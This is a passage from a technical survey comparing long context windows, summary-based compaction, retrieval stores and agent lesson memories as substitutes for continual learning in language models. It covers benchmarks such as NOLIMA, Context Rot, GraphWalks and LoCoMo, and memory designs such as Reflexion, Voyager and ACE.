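| Robustness to unfamiliar symbols | Weights | Changing the tokens hurt in-context learning more, in the tests by Ghosh and colleagues | The models had at most 13 billion weights |
| Robustness to other tasks | Unclear | Context suffers interference; weights suffer overwriting | The evidence on context comes mostly from simple mathematical tasks |

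The results for weights depend heavily on the training recipe. Bertsch and colleagues chose their LoRA settings using only one of their datasets. Ghosh and colleagues tried only full fine-tuning and did not search extensively for the best settings. Lampinen and colleagues changed the result on inference just by improving the training text, so a better recipe could change other rows too.

The results for context could also change with better models. Lampinen and colleagues did not test newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In-context learning was already stronger in the larger of the two Gemini models they tested. The 2026 grammar study used older and much smaller models than those companies now sell.

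## Tests of how well models use very long inputs

Researchers usually test whether a model can find one relevant line in a long text by planting something in the text and asking the model about it. They have made the tests harder as models mastered the easy ones.

### From one planted sentence to the whole input

The oldest test is the needle in a haystack. A tester inserts one sentence, the needle, into a long, unrelated text and asks the model a question about that sentence. In one example, the narrator says in the needle that the best writing tip they got from a college classmate was to write every week, and the tester asks for the best writing advice from that classmate. The question and the needle share most of their important words, so the model can succeed by matching words. By mid-2025 the leading models were getting nearly perfect scores.

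MRCR, short for multi-round co-reference resolution, hides several similar items, called needles, in a long invented conversation, and the model must return a specific one. A sample request in LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* is "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". Word matching finds every poem about tapirs, but the model must also track their order. The hardest common version has eight needles.

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that share almost no words with the needle. One question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. At 32,000 tokens, most of the models tested scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts, and GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. GPT-4o's short-text score shows that it knew the necessary facts, so the extra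 text must have caused the drop. Of these tests, *NOLIMA* is the closest to the bookkeeping example, where a correction about a software subscription has to help with an insurance premium. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends it to a million characters and requires the model to cite the needle, which guards against lucky guesses.

GraphWalks, a test from OpenAI, fills the context window with a network of nodes that have meaningless names, and the model has to follow the links. A tiny version might contain five links:

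a1 → b2, a1 → c3, b2 → d4, c3 → d4, c3 → e5

One type of question asks for all nodes exactly two steps from a1, which are d4 and e5. The other asks for the parents of d4, which are b2 and c3. In the real test, the links can be anywhere in a million tokens. The F1 score penalises both missing and wrong nodes, so a model that listed only d4 for the first question would score 0.67.

### "Context Rot"

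*Context Rot*, a July 2025 report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, is the best-known evidence that models get worse as inputs grow. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. All three researchers worked at Chroma, which sells retrieval software and so benefits if customers distrust long context windows. However, they published their code, so others can check the results.

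Earlier tests often made the task harder as they made the text longer. Hong and colleagues kept the question and the needle (the passage containing the answer) fixed and changed only the surrounding text, using eight lengths and eleven needle positions. Performance declined with length in every experiment, and it declined faster when the needle was less similar to the question. The needle's position made no notable difference.

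The researchers also added distractors, which are sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question, such as a tip from a college professor when the question asks for one from a classmate. Even one distractor lowered performance, and four lowered it further. When Claude models failed, they tended to respond that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

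Another experiment used questions about past conversations with a chat assistant. The full history averaged about 113,000 tokens, and a version with only the relevant parts averaged about 300. Every model did much better with the short version. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, said that the full history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did. This comparison somewhat overstates how well retrieval would work, because people had already picked out the relevant parts, which a real retrieval system would have to find itself.

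The simplest task was to copy a list of repeated words with one odd word in it. Accuracy fell as the list grew, and at 5,000 words Qwen3-8B stopped copying and wrote about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach. The output grew with the input, so this result does not isolate the effect of reading a long text.

### Scores in 2026

The newest large models do much better. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives these GraphWalks scores, where 256K and 1M are the approximate input lengths in tokens:

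| Model | Steps, 256K | Steps, 1M | Parents, 256K | Parents, 1M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7 | 74.3 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 99.96 | 97.5 |

All four models still did worse at a million tokens, but Mythos 5 lost only 2.5 points on the parents task, while Opus 4.8 lost 16. Part of the decline may come from the task, because a longer input also means a larger network to search. Scores are less comparable between companies than between Claude models, because Anthropic took the GPT-5.5 scores from OpenAI's announcement but corrected the scoring and clarified the question for its own models. Outsiders cannot repeat the million-token test through Anthropic's public service, because the problems slightly exceed its limit.

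CodingFleet, a software vendor that compiled scores from other sources, lists a score of 72.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 on parents at a million tokens. If that is right, the score at this length rose by about 25 points between February and June 2026.

OpenAI's figures for MRCR with eight needles show a similar gain. On inputs of 512,000 to one million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 96.3%. On inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, they scored 91.5% and 100%. Willison, an independent software developer who writes about language models, commented that OpenAI may have solved one of the field's long-standing problems.

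But progress has not been steady. In CodingFleet's compilation, GPT-5.5 scores 74.0% on the million-token MRCR test, so GPT-5.6 Sol brought no improvement. The same compilation lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 76%, Opus 4.7 at 32.2% and a Gemini 3 model at 26.3%. These figures are second-hand, and the page may have mislabelled some models.

The companies also choose which tests to report. OpenAI's two long-context results for Astra are both from MRCR, and it left the columns for Claude and Gemini blank. Anthropic's June card uses only GraphWalks. Neither test resembles *NOLIMA*, where the wording of the question gives no clue to where the answer is. There is less independent evidence. Opper, a platform that offers access to many models, lists an independent score of 81% for Astra on long-context reasoning, which suggests that broader tasks are still harder for it than MRCR. Small models still do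 poorly on *NOLIMA*. In November 2026, *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* reported that Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000.

Even a perfect score on these tests would answer only part of the question of whether long context can replace continual learning. The tests measure whether a model can find an answer in its input or work it out from what is there. They don't measure whether the model improves at a job between its first attempt and its fiftieth. A model that can return the second poem about tapirs could probably also return the accountant's second correction if someone asked for it. But on Friday nobody asks for the correction, so the model has to recognise that it applies. A poor score at a given length is therefore strong evidence that context cannot replace learning at that length, while a good score rules out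 only one reason it might fail to.

### Why performance falls

One proposed cause is that developers train models mostly on texts shorter than the ones they later serve. A model keeps track of how far apart two tokens are, and it has had little practice with very large distances. If this matters, then converting large distances into more familiar ones should help most on long inputs. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* includes two methods that do this, and its *NOLIMA* results for Qwen2.5-7B allow a check:

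| Method | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified model | 36.7% | 17.2% |
| Self-Extend | 36.2% | 22.8% |
| STRING | 38.0% | 26.7% |
| The paper's own method | 56.5% | 29.1% |

Self-Extend and STRING barely changed the score on the shorter text but clearly raised it on the longer one, as the explanation predicts. The paper's own method scored best at both lengths, but its score still fell by about half from the shorter text to the longer one. The familiar-distance methods helped Qwen3-4B less, and it scored only about 8% at 32,000 tokens with either of them. Unfamiliar distances therefore seem to be a cause, but probably not the main one in every model.

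Models can also be distracted by passages that resemble the one they need. *UNREAL* (2026) tested this by always including the passage with the answer and adding either random passages or ones that a search had picked as relevant. The relevant-looking passages did more harm than the same number of random ones, so length alone cannot explain the difference, and the gap widened as more passages were added. Similarly, Modarressi and colleagues found that models did worse when an irrelevant sentence contained words from the question. This is a serious problem for a bookkeeping assistant, because a year of invoices consists almost entirely of similar passages.

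But distraction doesn't seem to explain everything. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer inputs lower performance even when the model retrieves everything it needs. Hong and colleagues report in *Context Rot* that models did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were shuffled. Neither distraction nor length easily explains this result, because shuffling left the text's topic and length the same. They suggest that the structure of the text may affect how attention works, but they do not claim to know why.

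The third possible cause is fixation on earlier mistakes. Epoch AI notes that models in long conversations can give their own past errors too much weight, so users start a new chat. It also cites Vending-Bench, a test of running a vending-machine business, in which models sometimes "derail" and lose large sums well before their context windows are full. Fixation could explain this, but so could losing track of stock or misreading a message.

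Planted-sentence tests cannot reveal fixation because the text contains none of the model's own actions. A better test would give the model two work histories of equal length, one with its mistakes and one with those mistakes replaced by correct steps, and compare what it does next. Such a test might show an effect, since Rød and colleagues found that examples of an old pattern made a new one harder for models to learn. However, their models were small, and the examples were not the models' own mistakes.

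The best remedy depends on the cause. Training on longer texts might fix the trouble with distances, but it would not necessarily stop a model from repeating an error that is still in its input. Removing or rewriting the old text may work better for that.

### What compaction loses

Compaction replaces a long history with a summary, so it may reduce all of these problems, but it can also remove something the model will need. It happens mid-task, and *Beyond Compaction* (2026) warns that the agent cannot detect errors in the summary from the summary alone. In a long session, the software compacts the history repeatedly. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each new summary starts from the previous one, because rereading the full history every time would take too much compute. A detail missing from the first summary is therefore missing from later ones, unless the agent comes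 across it again.

Patel's lost optimisation shows how this can go wrong. Suppose he and the model try a simple version of some code, find that it is slow, and replace it with a faster but stranger-looking one. The summary records that the code was rewritten and now works. Later, the model sees the strange code, finds no reason for it and restores the simple version. Although the summary was accurate, the model could not tell from it that the reason for the rewrite was missing.

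*KVMem* (2026) states the general problem. Let H₁ be a history in which the simple version proved slow, H₂ one in which nobody tried it, and C the compaction step. If

C(H₁) = C(H₂)

then the model has the same summary in both cases and cannot tell from it whether the simple version is safe. A longer summary makes this less likely but takes up more of the window. As with a notes file, the choice of what to keep also comes before anyone knows what the agent will need. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps tossing a coin and recording the result. If the summary has a fixed maximum size, the agent must eventually lose some of the results.

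Patel's problem may be easier to fix than the coin tosses, because a reason is often short. According to *Learning What Not to Forget* (2026), the prompt for ACON, a method for compressing agents' histories, includes an explicit request for the "rationale behind actions taken so far". It is unclear whether the main commercial products do the same. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) found in October 2026 that neither Claude Code's compaction prompt nor those used in OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer services had been published.

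#### Measuring the loss

Compressing an input can lower a model's score more than lengthening it. The November tests of Qwen2.5-7B allow a rough comparison using LLMLingua-2, which shortens a prompt by deleting less important tokens. On a question-answering task, the model scored 86.4% with the full text at 4,000 tokens and 56.2% with that text compressed. With the full text at 64,000 tokens, it scored 71.4%. Deleting tokens is cruder than writing a summary, however, and a good summariser might lose much less.

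*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested actual summaries. The researchers stopped an agent at a decision and sampled 24 possible next actions under each of three conditions: with the summary, with only as much recent history as fits in the same space, and with the full history. The agent did not carry out any of these actions, so the researchers could compare its choices from the same point. They argue that an agent can go wrong because the summary lost facts, but also because the agent misjudges its progress or fails to use something the summary kept. They could not fully separate these causes. Karpathy's trouble with nanochat was a failure to use available information, since the agents could see his code and still tried to replace it.

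*SUMONE* (2026) measures how much information a summary retains by blanking out parts of the old history and testing how well a model can reconstruct them with the summary's help. This measure is useful, but a summary could score well by keeping details that no later task needs.

#### Keeping the history within reach

*You don't need long context* concludes from its experiments that agents can complete many long tasks without keeping the whole history in the window. Anthropic's tests support this. For BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic let Mythos 5 use up to 10 million tokens and compacted the context at 200,000, a fifth of the available window, and the model scored 88.0%. Compaction may do less harm in web search than in other tasks, though, because most of the pages an agent reads are useless.

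Developers can also preserve the parts of a long input most likely to matter. The computer-use agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) keeps the original request, the latest screen view and the last few steps unchanged. It summarises older steps but leaves out the screen positions of old buttons because they could mislead it later. The summary can keep a figure from a spreadsheet and the name of its source file, so the agent can go back and check.

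OpenAI has gone further with GPT-6 Astra. It concedes in the model's announcement that each compaction "can leave out details about why a fix failed", which is much like what happened to Patel. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can now keep running notes instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary, and it can search earlier context windows for anything missing from the notes. OpenAI introduced the feature as an experiment in September 2026 and planned to make it Astra's default within weeks. The feature would preserve the reason for Patel's optimisation, but the model would still have to look for that reason before changing the code.

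## Tests of retrieval stores

Searching old context windows is a form of retrieval, which many firms already rely on. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes retrieval as the default when a business wants a model to answer questions about its own documents. It also notes that retrieval moves the reliability problem from the model to the search, because a model given the wrong passage will quote it.

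### How a search can miss the lesson

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, used a fairly typical system:

1. The software splits the texts into chunks of 1,000 tokens. Neighbouring chunks share 300 tokens, so a passage at a boundary keeps some of its surroundings.
2. An embedding model computes each chunk's embedding, also called its vector.
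3. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too. The software scores each chunk by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding up the results, and it keeps the best 20.
4. A second model reads the question alongside each of the 20 chunks and scores them again. The best four go into the prompt.

Many systems skip the second scoring. The model that answers the question never sees the rest of the store.

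Suppose vectors have only three numbers, standing for software, insurance and payment. Real ones have hundreds or thousands, without such clear meanings. On Friday the bookkeeping assistant asks how to book the insurance premium, and the question's vector is (0, 0.8, 0.6).

| Stored text | Vector | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Pay the insurer by bank transfer" | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| "Our insurance policy number has changed" | (0, 1, 0) | 0.80 |
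| "Spread the design-software subscription over twelve months" | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.36 |

If the software gives the assistant only the top two results, the assistant gets the payment method and the policy number but not the accountant's correction. A better embedding might include a number for costs that cover a long period, which would raise the correction's score. But the embedding model computes the vector on Monday, so the same problem arises as when someone writes a note.

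An agent can instead search the files by keyword, for example with grep, a standard program that finds lines containing given text. It can then read the results and try again with other words. The keyword tool in *A-RAG* (2026) matches terms literally, so its instructions call for terms of one to three words. A search for "insurance" or "premium" would miss the correction again. A search for "twelve months" would find it, but an agent that thought to try those words would already know part of the answer.

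Some newer tests include questions whose wording does not help a system find the relevant memory. *T-Mem* (2026) uses one such test, LoCoMo-Plus, in which only a story or a cause connects the question to the memory.

### The limit on what a vector can represent

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that a retrieval system using vectors of a fixed size can return only some combinations of documents as its top results, no matter how well the embedding model is trained.

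The simplest case has two numbers per vector. If all vectors have length one, every document and query is a point on a circle, and a query's top two results are the two documents nearest to it. With four documents at north, east, south and west, some query will return north and east, but none will return north and south. Moving the documents doesn't help, because the two nearest are always neighbours on the circle. With three numbers per vector, the documents can sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid, where some query will return each pair.

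In general, for n documents, of which a query should return k, and vectors of d numbers, a search can return every combination only if

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

Here C(n, k) is the number of possible combinations, and 2γ is the smallest acceptable gap between the scores of right and wrong documents. The proof shows that two queries with different right answers must lie at least 2γ apart, and a sphere can hold only a limited number of points that far apart.

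With a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, a retrieval system needs at least 12 numbers per vector to be able to return any pair of documents. It needs at least 425 to return any set of 100, and at least 3,296 to return any set of 1,000. Large web search systems mostly use fewer than 1,000 numbers per vector.

These are minimums, and Weller and colleagues needed several times as many numbers when they adjusted vectors directly to fit the right answers, ignoring language. Even so, their results suggest that vectors of 1,024 numbers could retrieve any pair from about four million documents. A bookkeeping assistant looking for one or two notes is therefore far from the limit, but the limit might matter for a request such as "find every invoice we booked under the old rule".

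#### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues also built a dataset called LIMIT, which looks very easy. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things one person likes. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and two documents match each query. The scores below are the percentage of matching documents each method found.

| Method | Type | In the top 2 | In the top 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
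| Qwen3 Embedding | One vector per text | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Embedding | One vector per text | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Promptriever | One vector per text | 3.0 | 18.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | Many vectors per text | 23.1 | 54.8 |
| BM25 | Keywords | 85.7 | 93.6 |

The theorem doesn't explain these failures. Only 46 of the documents are ever right answers, and when the researchers adjusted the vectors directly, 12 numbers per vector were enough to represent every pair of those documents. The models in the table use thousands of numbers per vector. Weller and colleagues accept that this points to other weaknesses.

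The cause is still in dispute. *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (2026) describes a study that attributes much of the problem to domain shift, a difference between the documents and the models' training text. But when Weller and colleagues trained a model on examples similar to the test's, it still found at most 2.8% of the right documents in its top ten results. According to *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (October 2026), models on realistic tests also fall far short of what their vectors could represent. This shortfall matters more to an ordinary firm than the theorem does, because longer vectors alone would not fix it.

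### Ways around the limit

BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. In effect, its vectors have one number for every word in the vocabulary, so it can return far more combinations of documents. But it works poorly when the query and the documents use different words for the same thing. On a version of LIMIT with only the 46 relevant documents, Weller and colleagues replaced the listed items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while Qwen3's fell by 39%.

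Multi-vector search stores a vector for each token. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves that single vectors sometimes must be exponentially larger to do the same job. In May 2026, *No More K-means* reported a multi-vector method that found 98.1% of LIMIT's relevant documents in its top 100 results. However, the storage needed grows with text length. *NeoMME* (2026) also cautions that results on artificial tests do not show that multi-vector search is better at every task.

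A model can also read the documents directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 46 relevant documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt and answered every query correctly. This approach works only if the documents fit in the context window.

The theorem also covers only a single search. An agent can run one search for north and another for south, then combine the results. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) tested agents with either grep or vector search on 116 questions about long chat histories. When the search results went straight into the context, grep did better in all ten pairings of a model with a harness. With Claude Opus 4.6, grep scored 93.1% and vector search 83.6% in the researchers' own harness, but the gap was smaller in Claude Code, at 76.7% to 75.0%. When the harness saved the results to a file for the agent to open, vector search did better in five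 of the ten pairings.

These results are weaker evidence for grep than they look. The researchers' harness gave the agent 15 vector-search results before it started, so the grep agents had help from vector search. In a second experiment with the same harness, model and full histories, vector search scored 92.2% and grep 89.7%. Most answers were also dates, counts or other details that appear word for word in the history, which suits grep, as Sen and colleagues acknowledge. The study suggests that keyword search is good enough for an agent to recall facts, but it provides little evidence on whether keyword search can find lessons worded differently from the query.

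### Adding facts: retrieval or fine-tuning

The classic comparison is by Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* They wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended. The models could either search Wikipedia articles about the events or train on them. Yang and colleagues repeated the idea in January 2026 with more than 10,000 questions about events in 2024, designed to require combining several facts. Both studies included Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023:

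| Mistral 7B | Events of 2023 | Events of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new information | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Fine-tuned on articles | 50.4% | 32.0% |
| Fine-tuned on articles and ten paraphrases | 58.8% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on questions and answers | not tested | 81.3% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 65.4% |

In both studies, retrieval easily beat fine-tuning on articles without paraphrases. Ovadia and colleagues also found that combining retrieval with fine-tuning worked worse than retrieval alone. The model fine-tuned without paraphrases scored 81.0% when it also used retrieval.

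The 81.3% for training on questions and answers is surprising, and it may overstate how much the model learned about the events. One AI model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same event descriptions. The fine-tuned model could have learned the tested facts, or just how to guess answers from the way such questions are usually written. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training can mix the two kinds of learning. Training on questions about one set of events and testing on another would show how much of the score came from learning the question format.

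Still, the result fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning works much better when the training text already states what follows from the facts. Someone has to produce that text for every new fact, whereas a retrieval store can use the accountant's correction unchanged.

### Searching the history or reading all of it

Two tests dominate research on memory for chat assistants. LoCoMo has ten long conversations and nearly 2,000 questions about them. LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own chat history of about 100,000 tokens. These questions cover facts and preferences the user mentioned, things the assistant said, dates, facts that later changed, and information spread over several sessions.

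*Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) used both tests to compare a full history with Mem0, a widely used memory system. In its Mem0 set-up, a small model, GPT-5-nano, extracted separate facts from the conversation, reducing about 101,600 tokens to 2,900. For each question, the system retrieved the 20 closest facts and gave them to GPT-5-mini. In the full-history condition, GPT-5-mini received the whole conversation.

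| Test | Mem0 | Full history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoCoMo | 57.7% | 92.9% |
| LongMemEval | 49.0% | 82.4% |
| PersonaMem v2, on users' personal traits | 62.5% | 69.8% |

But GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, scored 48.2% on LongMemEval with everything in context, slightly below Mem0 with GPT-5-mini.

Much of Mem0's loss probably came from extracting the facts, since no search could find a detail that GPT-5-nano had left out. Sen and colleagues tested agents that searched the original messages, along with a list of extracted dates, and these often scored above 80% on LongMemEval questions. Their tests used different models and fewer questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a store should keep the original text.

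Mem0 cost about 4 cents to process a conversation and 0.13 cents per question after that, while answering a question with the full history cost 2.9 cents before any caching discount. Even with the discount, Mem0 became cheaper after about ten questions. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes a compromise in which the system searches first and reads the full text only when the search isn't enough.

The better choice also depends on where the evidence is. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) concludes that long context works better when the evidence is spread evenly over many documents, and retrieval works better when it is in a few places. The grep results fit this, since questions that combined several sessions were the hardest for four of the five models in the researchers' own harness.

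#### Why the published scores are hard to compare

Developers of memory systems advertise their scores on these tests, but the scores depend heavily on which model answers the questions and which model marks the answers. *MemMachine* (2026) used answering models ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit had GPT-5-mini judge each answer three times and took the majority verdict. *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026) scored LoCoMo answers by how many words they shared with the official answers. A developer could report a large improvement after changing only the model.

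The tests themselves have faults. *Mnemosyne* (2025) found official LoCoMo answers that were wrong or unclear, and *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* warns that easy questions dominate LoCoMo's overall average. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) objects that both tests mix memory with reasoning, so a system can score higher just by using a more capable model. All three papers present their own memory systems, which could bias their criticisms, but anyone can check whether the LoCoMo answers are wrong.

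The full-history baseline is an even bigger problem for LoCoMo. Its conversations average only 16,000 tokens, which fits in any current model's context window, so users may not need a memory system that scores below 92.9%. LongMemEval is harder, and its histories can exceed a million tokens, according to *Memanto* (2026).

Like the planted-sentence tests, both measure only recall. *MemoryBench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether systems learn from users' feedback and finds current ones "far from satisfying". *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of recall tests. In its test, plain full context beat dedicated memory systems, including Mem0.

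### How far a store can replace learning

A retrieval store does well on the first of the five tests of substitution, which is whether learning lasts. Stored text does not fade, and search worked nearly as well in a larger store in tests by Sen and colleagues. When they increased the histories from 5 sessions to between 39 and 66, accuracy mostly changed by only a few points. But the longest histories were only about 100,000 tokens, which Epoch AI would count as a single day of work.

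Retrieval stores also handle changed facts well. On questions about such facts, the grep agents in the researchers' own harness scored between 78% and 94%. A stored document also shows where a fact came from, whereas *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that knowledge in weights is hard to trace to a source. However, *FineTuneBench* (2024) reported that models did not reliably follow retrieved text that contradicted their training. This could be a problem for a house rule that departs from normal accounting, though newer models may be better at following such text.

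Retrieval also costs less to run, since the model reads only a few passages however large the store becomes. Its weak point is transfer to new cases, because the search has to match Monday's correction with Friday's premium before the model sees both.

The remaining test is whether a store can supply skill as well as facts. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that it cannot really do so. Retrieval changes what the model reads but not the model itself, so even an agent that stores skills as code depends on its original abilities to combine them in new ways. This is a fair description of the mechanism, but the agent's work can still improve. A stored procedure can let a model do something it would otherwise get wrong. Well-chosen examples can too, as Bertsch and colleagues found when models sorted bank customers' messages.

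*Externalise the Memory* (October 2026) tested the claim more directly, with an agent that has to reach targets in an environment. Adding retrieved experience to a model with fixed weights raised its success rate by 34 percentage points, nearly tripling it. In a preregistered comparison, the success rate was also 23 points higher with retrieval than with the experience trained into the weights. The experiment covered only one kind of task, and a better training method might have narrowed the gap, but retrieval clearly improved how the agent acted.

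Judgement is harder to capture in a retrieval store. Even if the store held a video editor's past cuts and the reasons for them, finding the ones relevant to a new joke would require a search that can match jokes by what makes them alike.

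## Agent memory: how lessons are carried from one task to the next

A search can find a lesson only if the agent stored it in a usable form. In most lesson memories, the agent writes the entries itself. Designs differ in what they store, but nearly all follow the same six-step cycle.

### One lesson through the cycle

In a test by Asawa and colleagues, for example, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews, whose tables have obscure names such as "g2_reviews". Prices are in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for some other products. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and the fewer it uses, the higher it scores. A question might ask for the average price of a pair of headphones.

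1. Record the episode. The agent queries the price column, gets 4,999 and answers $4,999. The software saves the question, the queries, the results and the answer.
2. Judge the outcome. The test reports that the answer is wrong.
3. Extract a lesson. The model looks for the cause, notices a cable priced at 799, and writes "Electronics prices are in cents, so divide by 100."
4. Merge it with what is stored. The store already has the entry "Prices are in dollars", which the agent wrote after a question about books. The agent has to narrow the old entry, or the two will contradict each other.
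5. Select it later. When another question about electronics prices arrives, the software either loads the whole store into the context window or searches it for relevant entries.
6. Apply it. The agent divides by 100 at once and saves several queries.

Halfway through the test, a migration renames tables and changes the format of some columns. Suppose electronics prices are now in dollars instead of cents. An agent following its old lesson divides them by 100 and reports that $49.99 headphones cost 50 cents. The query is still valid, so the database returns no error, and the agent learns of the mistake only if it gets feedback on the answer. It then has to trace the mistake to its own note and rewrite that note, for example as "Electronics prices were in cents before the migration and are in dollars now." Asawa and colleagues found that current systems often do this badly, keeping early wrong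 beliefs even when the feedback contradicts them.

### Early designs: self-criticism, code and workflows

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), agents write critiques of their own failed attempts. One model attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model writes down what went wrong, based on the attempt and its score. The agent then tries again with up to three of these reflections in its context window.

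In one household simulation, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It looked for the mug first, lost track of the lamp and failed. In a written reflection, the agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should have started there, and its next attempt succeeded. Over 12 rounds of trials, an agent built on GPT-3 that used such reflections completed 130 of 134 household tasks, while a version without them stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On a set of 100 questions, an agent that saw both its previous attempt and a reflection on it improved by 8 percentage points more than one that saw only the attempt.

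But these agents were retrying tasks they had just failed, and a lesson such as "The lamp is on desk 1" is useful only in that room. The results therefore show that written criticism can help an agent correct itself on the same task, which is easier than carrying a lesson to a new one. Reflection also did not help much where the agent needed to explore more widely. On a simulated shopping site, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving.

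*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and stores working programs instead of advice. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as making a stone shovel, and writes code for it. The game reports errors, and a second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the code has achieved the goal. If it has, the agent saves the program in a library, labelled with an embedding of its description. For each new task, the agent retrieves the five most relevant programs and can call them in new code, so a program for making a tool can reuse one for collecting wood.

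The agent found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. The sequence of tasks contributed more to this result than the library did. Replacing that sequence with a random one cut the number of items by 93%, and removing the check by the second copy cut it by 73%. Without the library, progress tended to level off in the later stages of the game.

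Wang and colleagues then moved the agent to a new Minecraft world and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. The agent succeeded all 12 times with the library and 11 times without it. The library mainly saved time: the agent needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds with it, depending on the task, and 26 to 36 without it. The library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which went from no successes to four. This is good evidence that skills stored as code can be reused in a new world, although the agents tried each task only three times and Minecraft's rules were the same in both worlds.

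*Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) describes a way to store reusable procedures for websites. A model identifies the routines shared by past experiences, each consisting of an instruction and the steps the agent took. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes the results as templates drawn from successful attempts, with blanks for the details. A workflow for finding an old purchase might be "open the account page, open the order history, go to {page}, read {field}". This is easier to adapt than a full record of finding one purchase, but it depends on the next website working in a similar way.

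### Cheat sheets and playbooks

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025) introduced a document of strategies and code snippets that the model updates as it works through a series of problems. The model can select what to keep without being given correct answers. In the version that later researchers tested most, the model rewrites the document after each problem.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, found that with this approach a single update can erase most of an agent's notes. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 updates, the sheet was 18,282 tokens long and the agent scored 66.7%. The next update shrank the sheet to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without a sheet. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. The model has to reproduce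 nearly all of a long document to keep it intact through a rewrite, and sooner or later it may write a summary instead.

Their own design, ACE, never rewrites the whole document. It divides the work among three roles, which the same model can fill:

- The Generator attempts the task and marks which entries in the playbook helped or misled it.
- The Reflector studies the attempt and works out what to learn from it, refining its conclusions over several rounds if necessary.
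- The Curator turns those conclusions into short new entries.

Ordinary software, with no model involved, then adds the entries to the playbook. Each entry has an identifier and two counters that track how often it helped and how often it did harm. When the database changes, the harm counter on "divide by 100" should start to rise, and the system can correct that entry without touching the others. The software also compares embeddings to find and remove duplicates.

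With DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4% when the Reflector could see correct solutions to the training tasks. Without those solutions, the score still reached 57.2%, because running the code already showed the Reflector much of what had gone wrong. Putting worked examples in the context window raised the score to only 46.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of ACE that rewrote the whole playbook at each update instead of editing individual items. On AppWorld's normal tasks, the agent scored 53.3% with no playbook, 56.9% with full rewrites and 70.3% with item-by-item edits. Most of the gain therefore depended on how the system merged new lessons with old ones. ACE also helped a newer model, GPT-5.1, which went from 54.2% to 65.8% on the normal tasks when it kept learning during the test.

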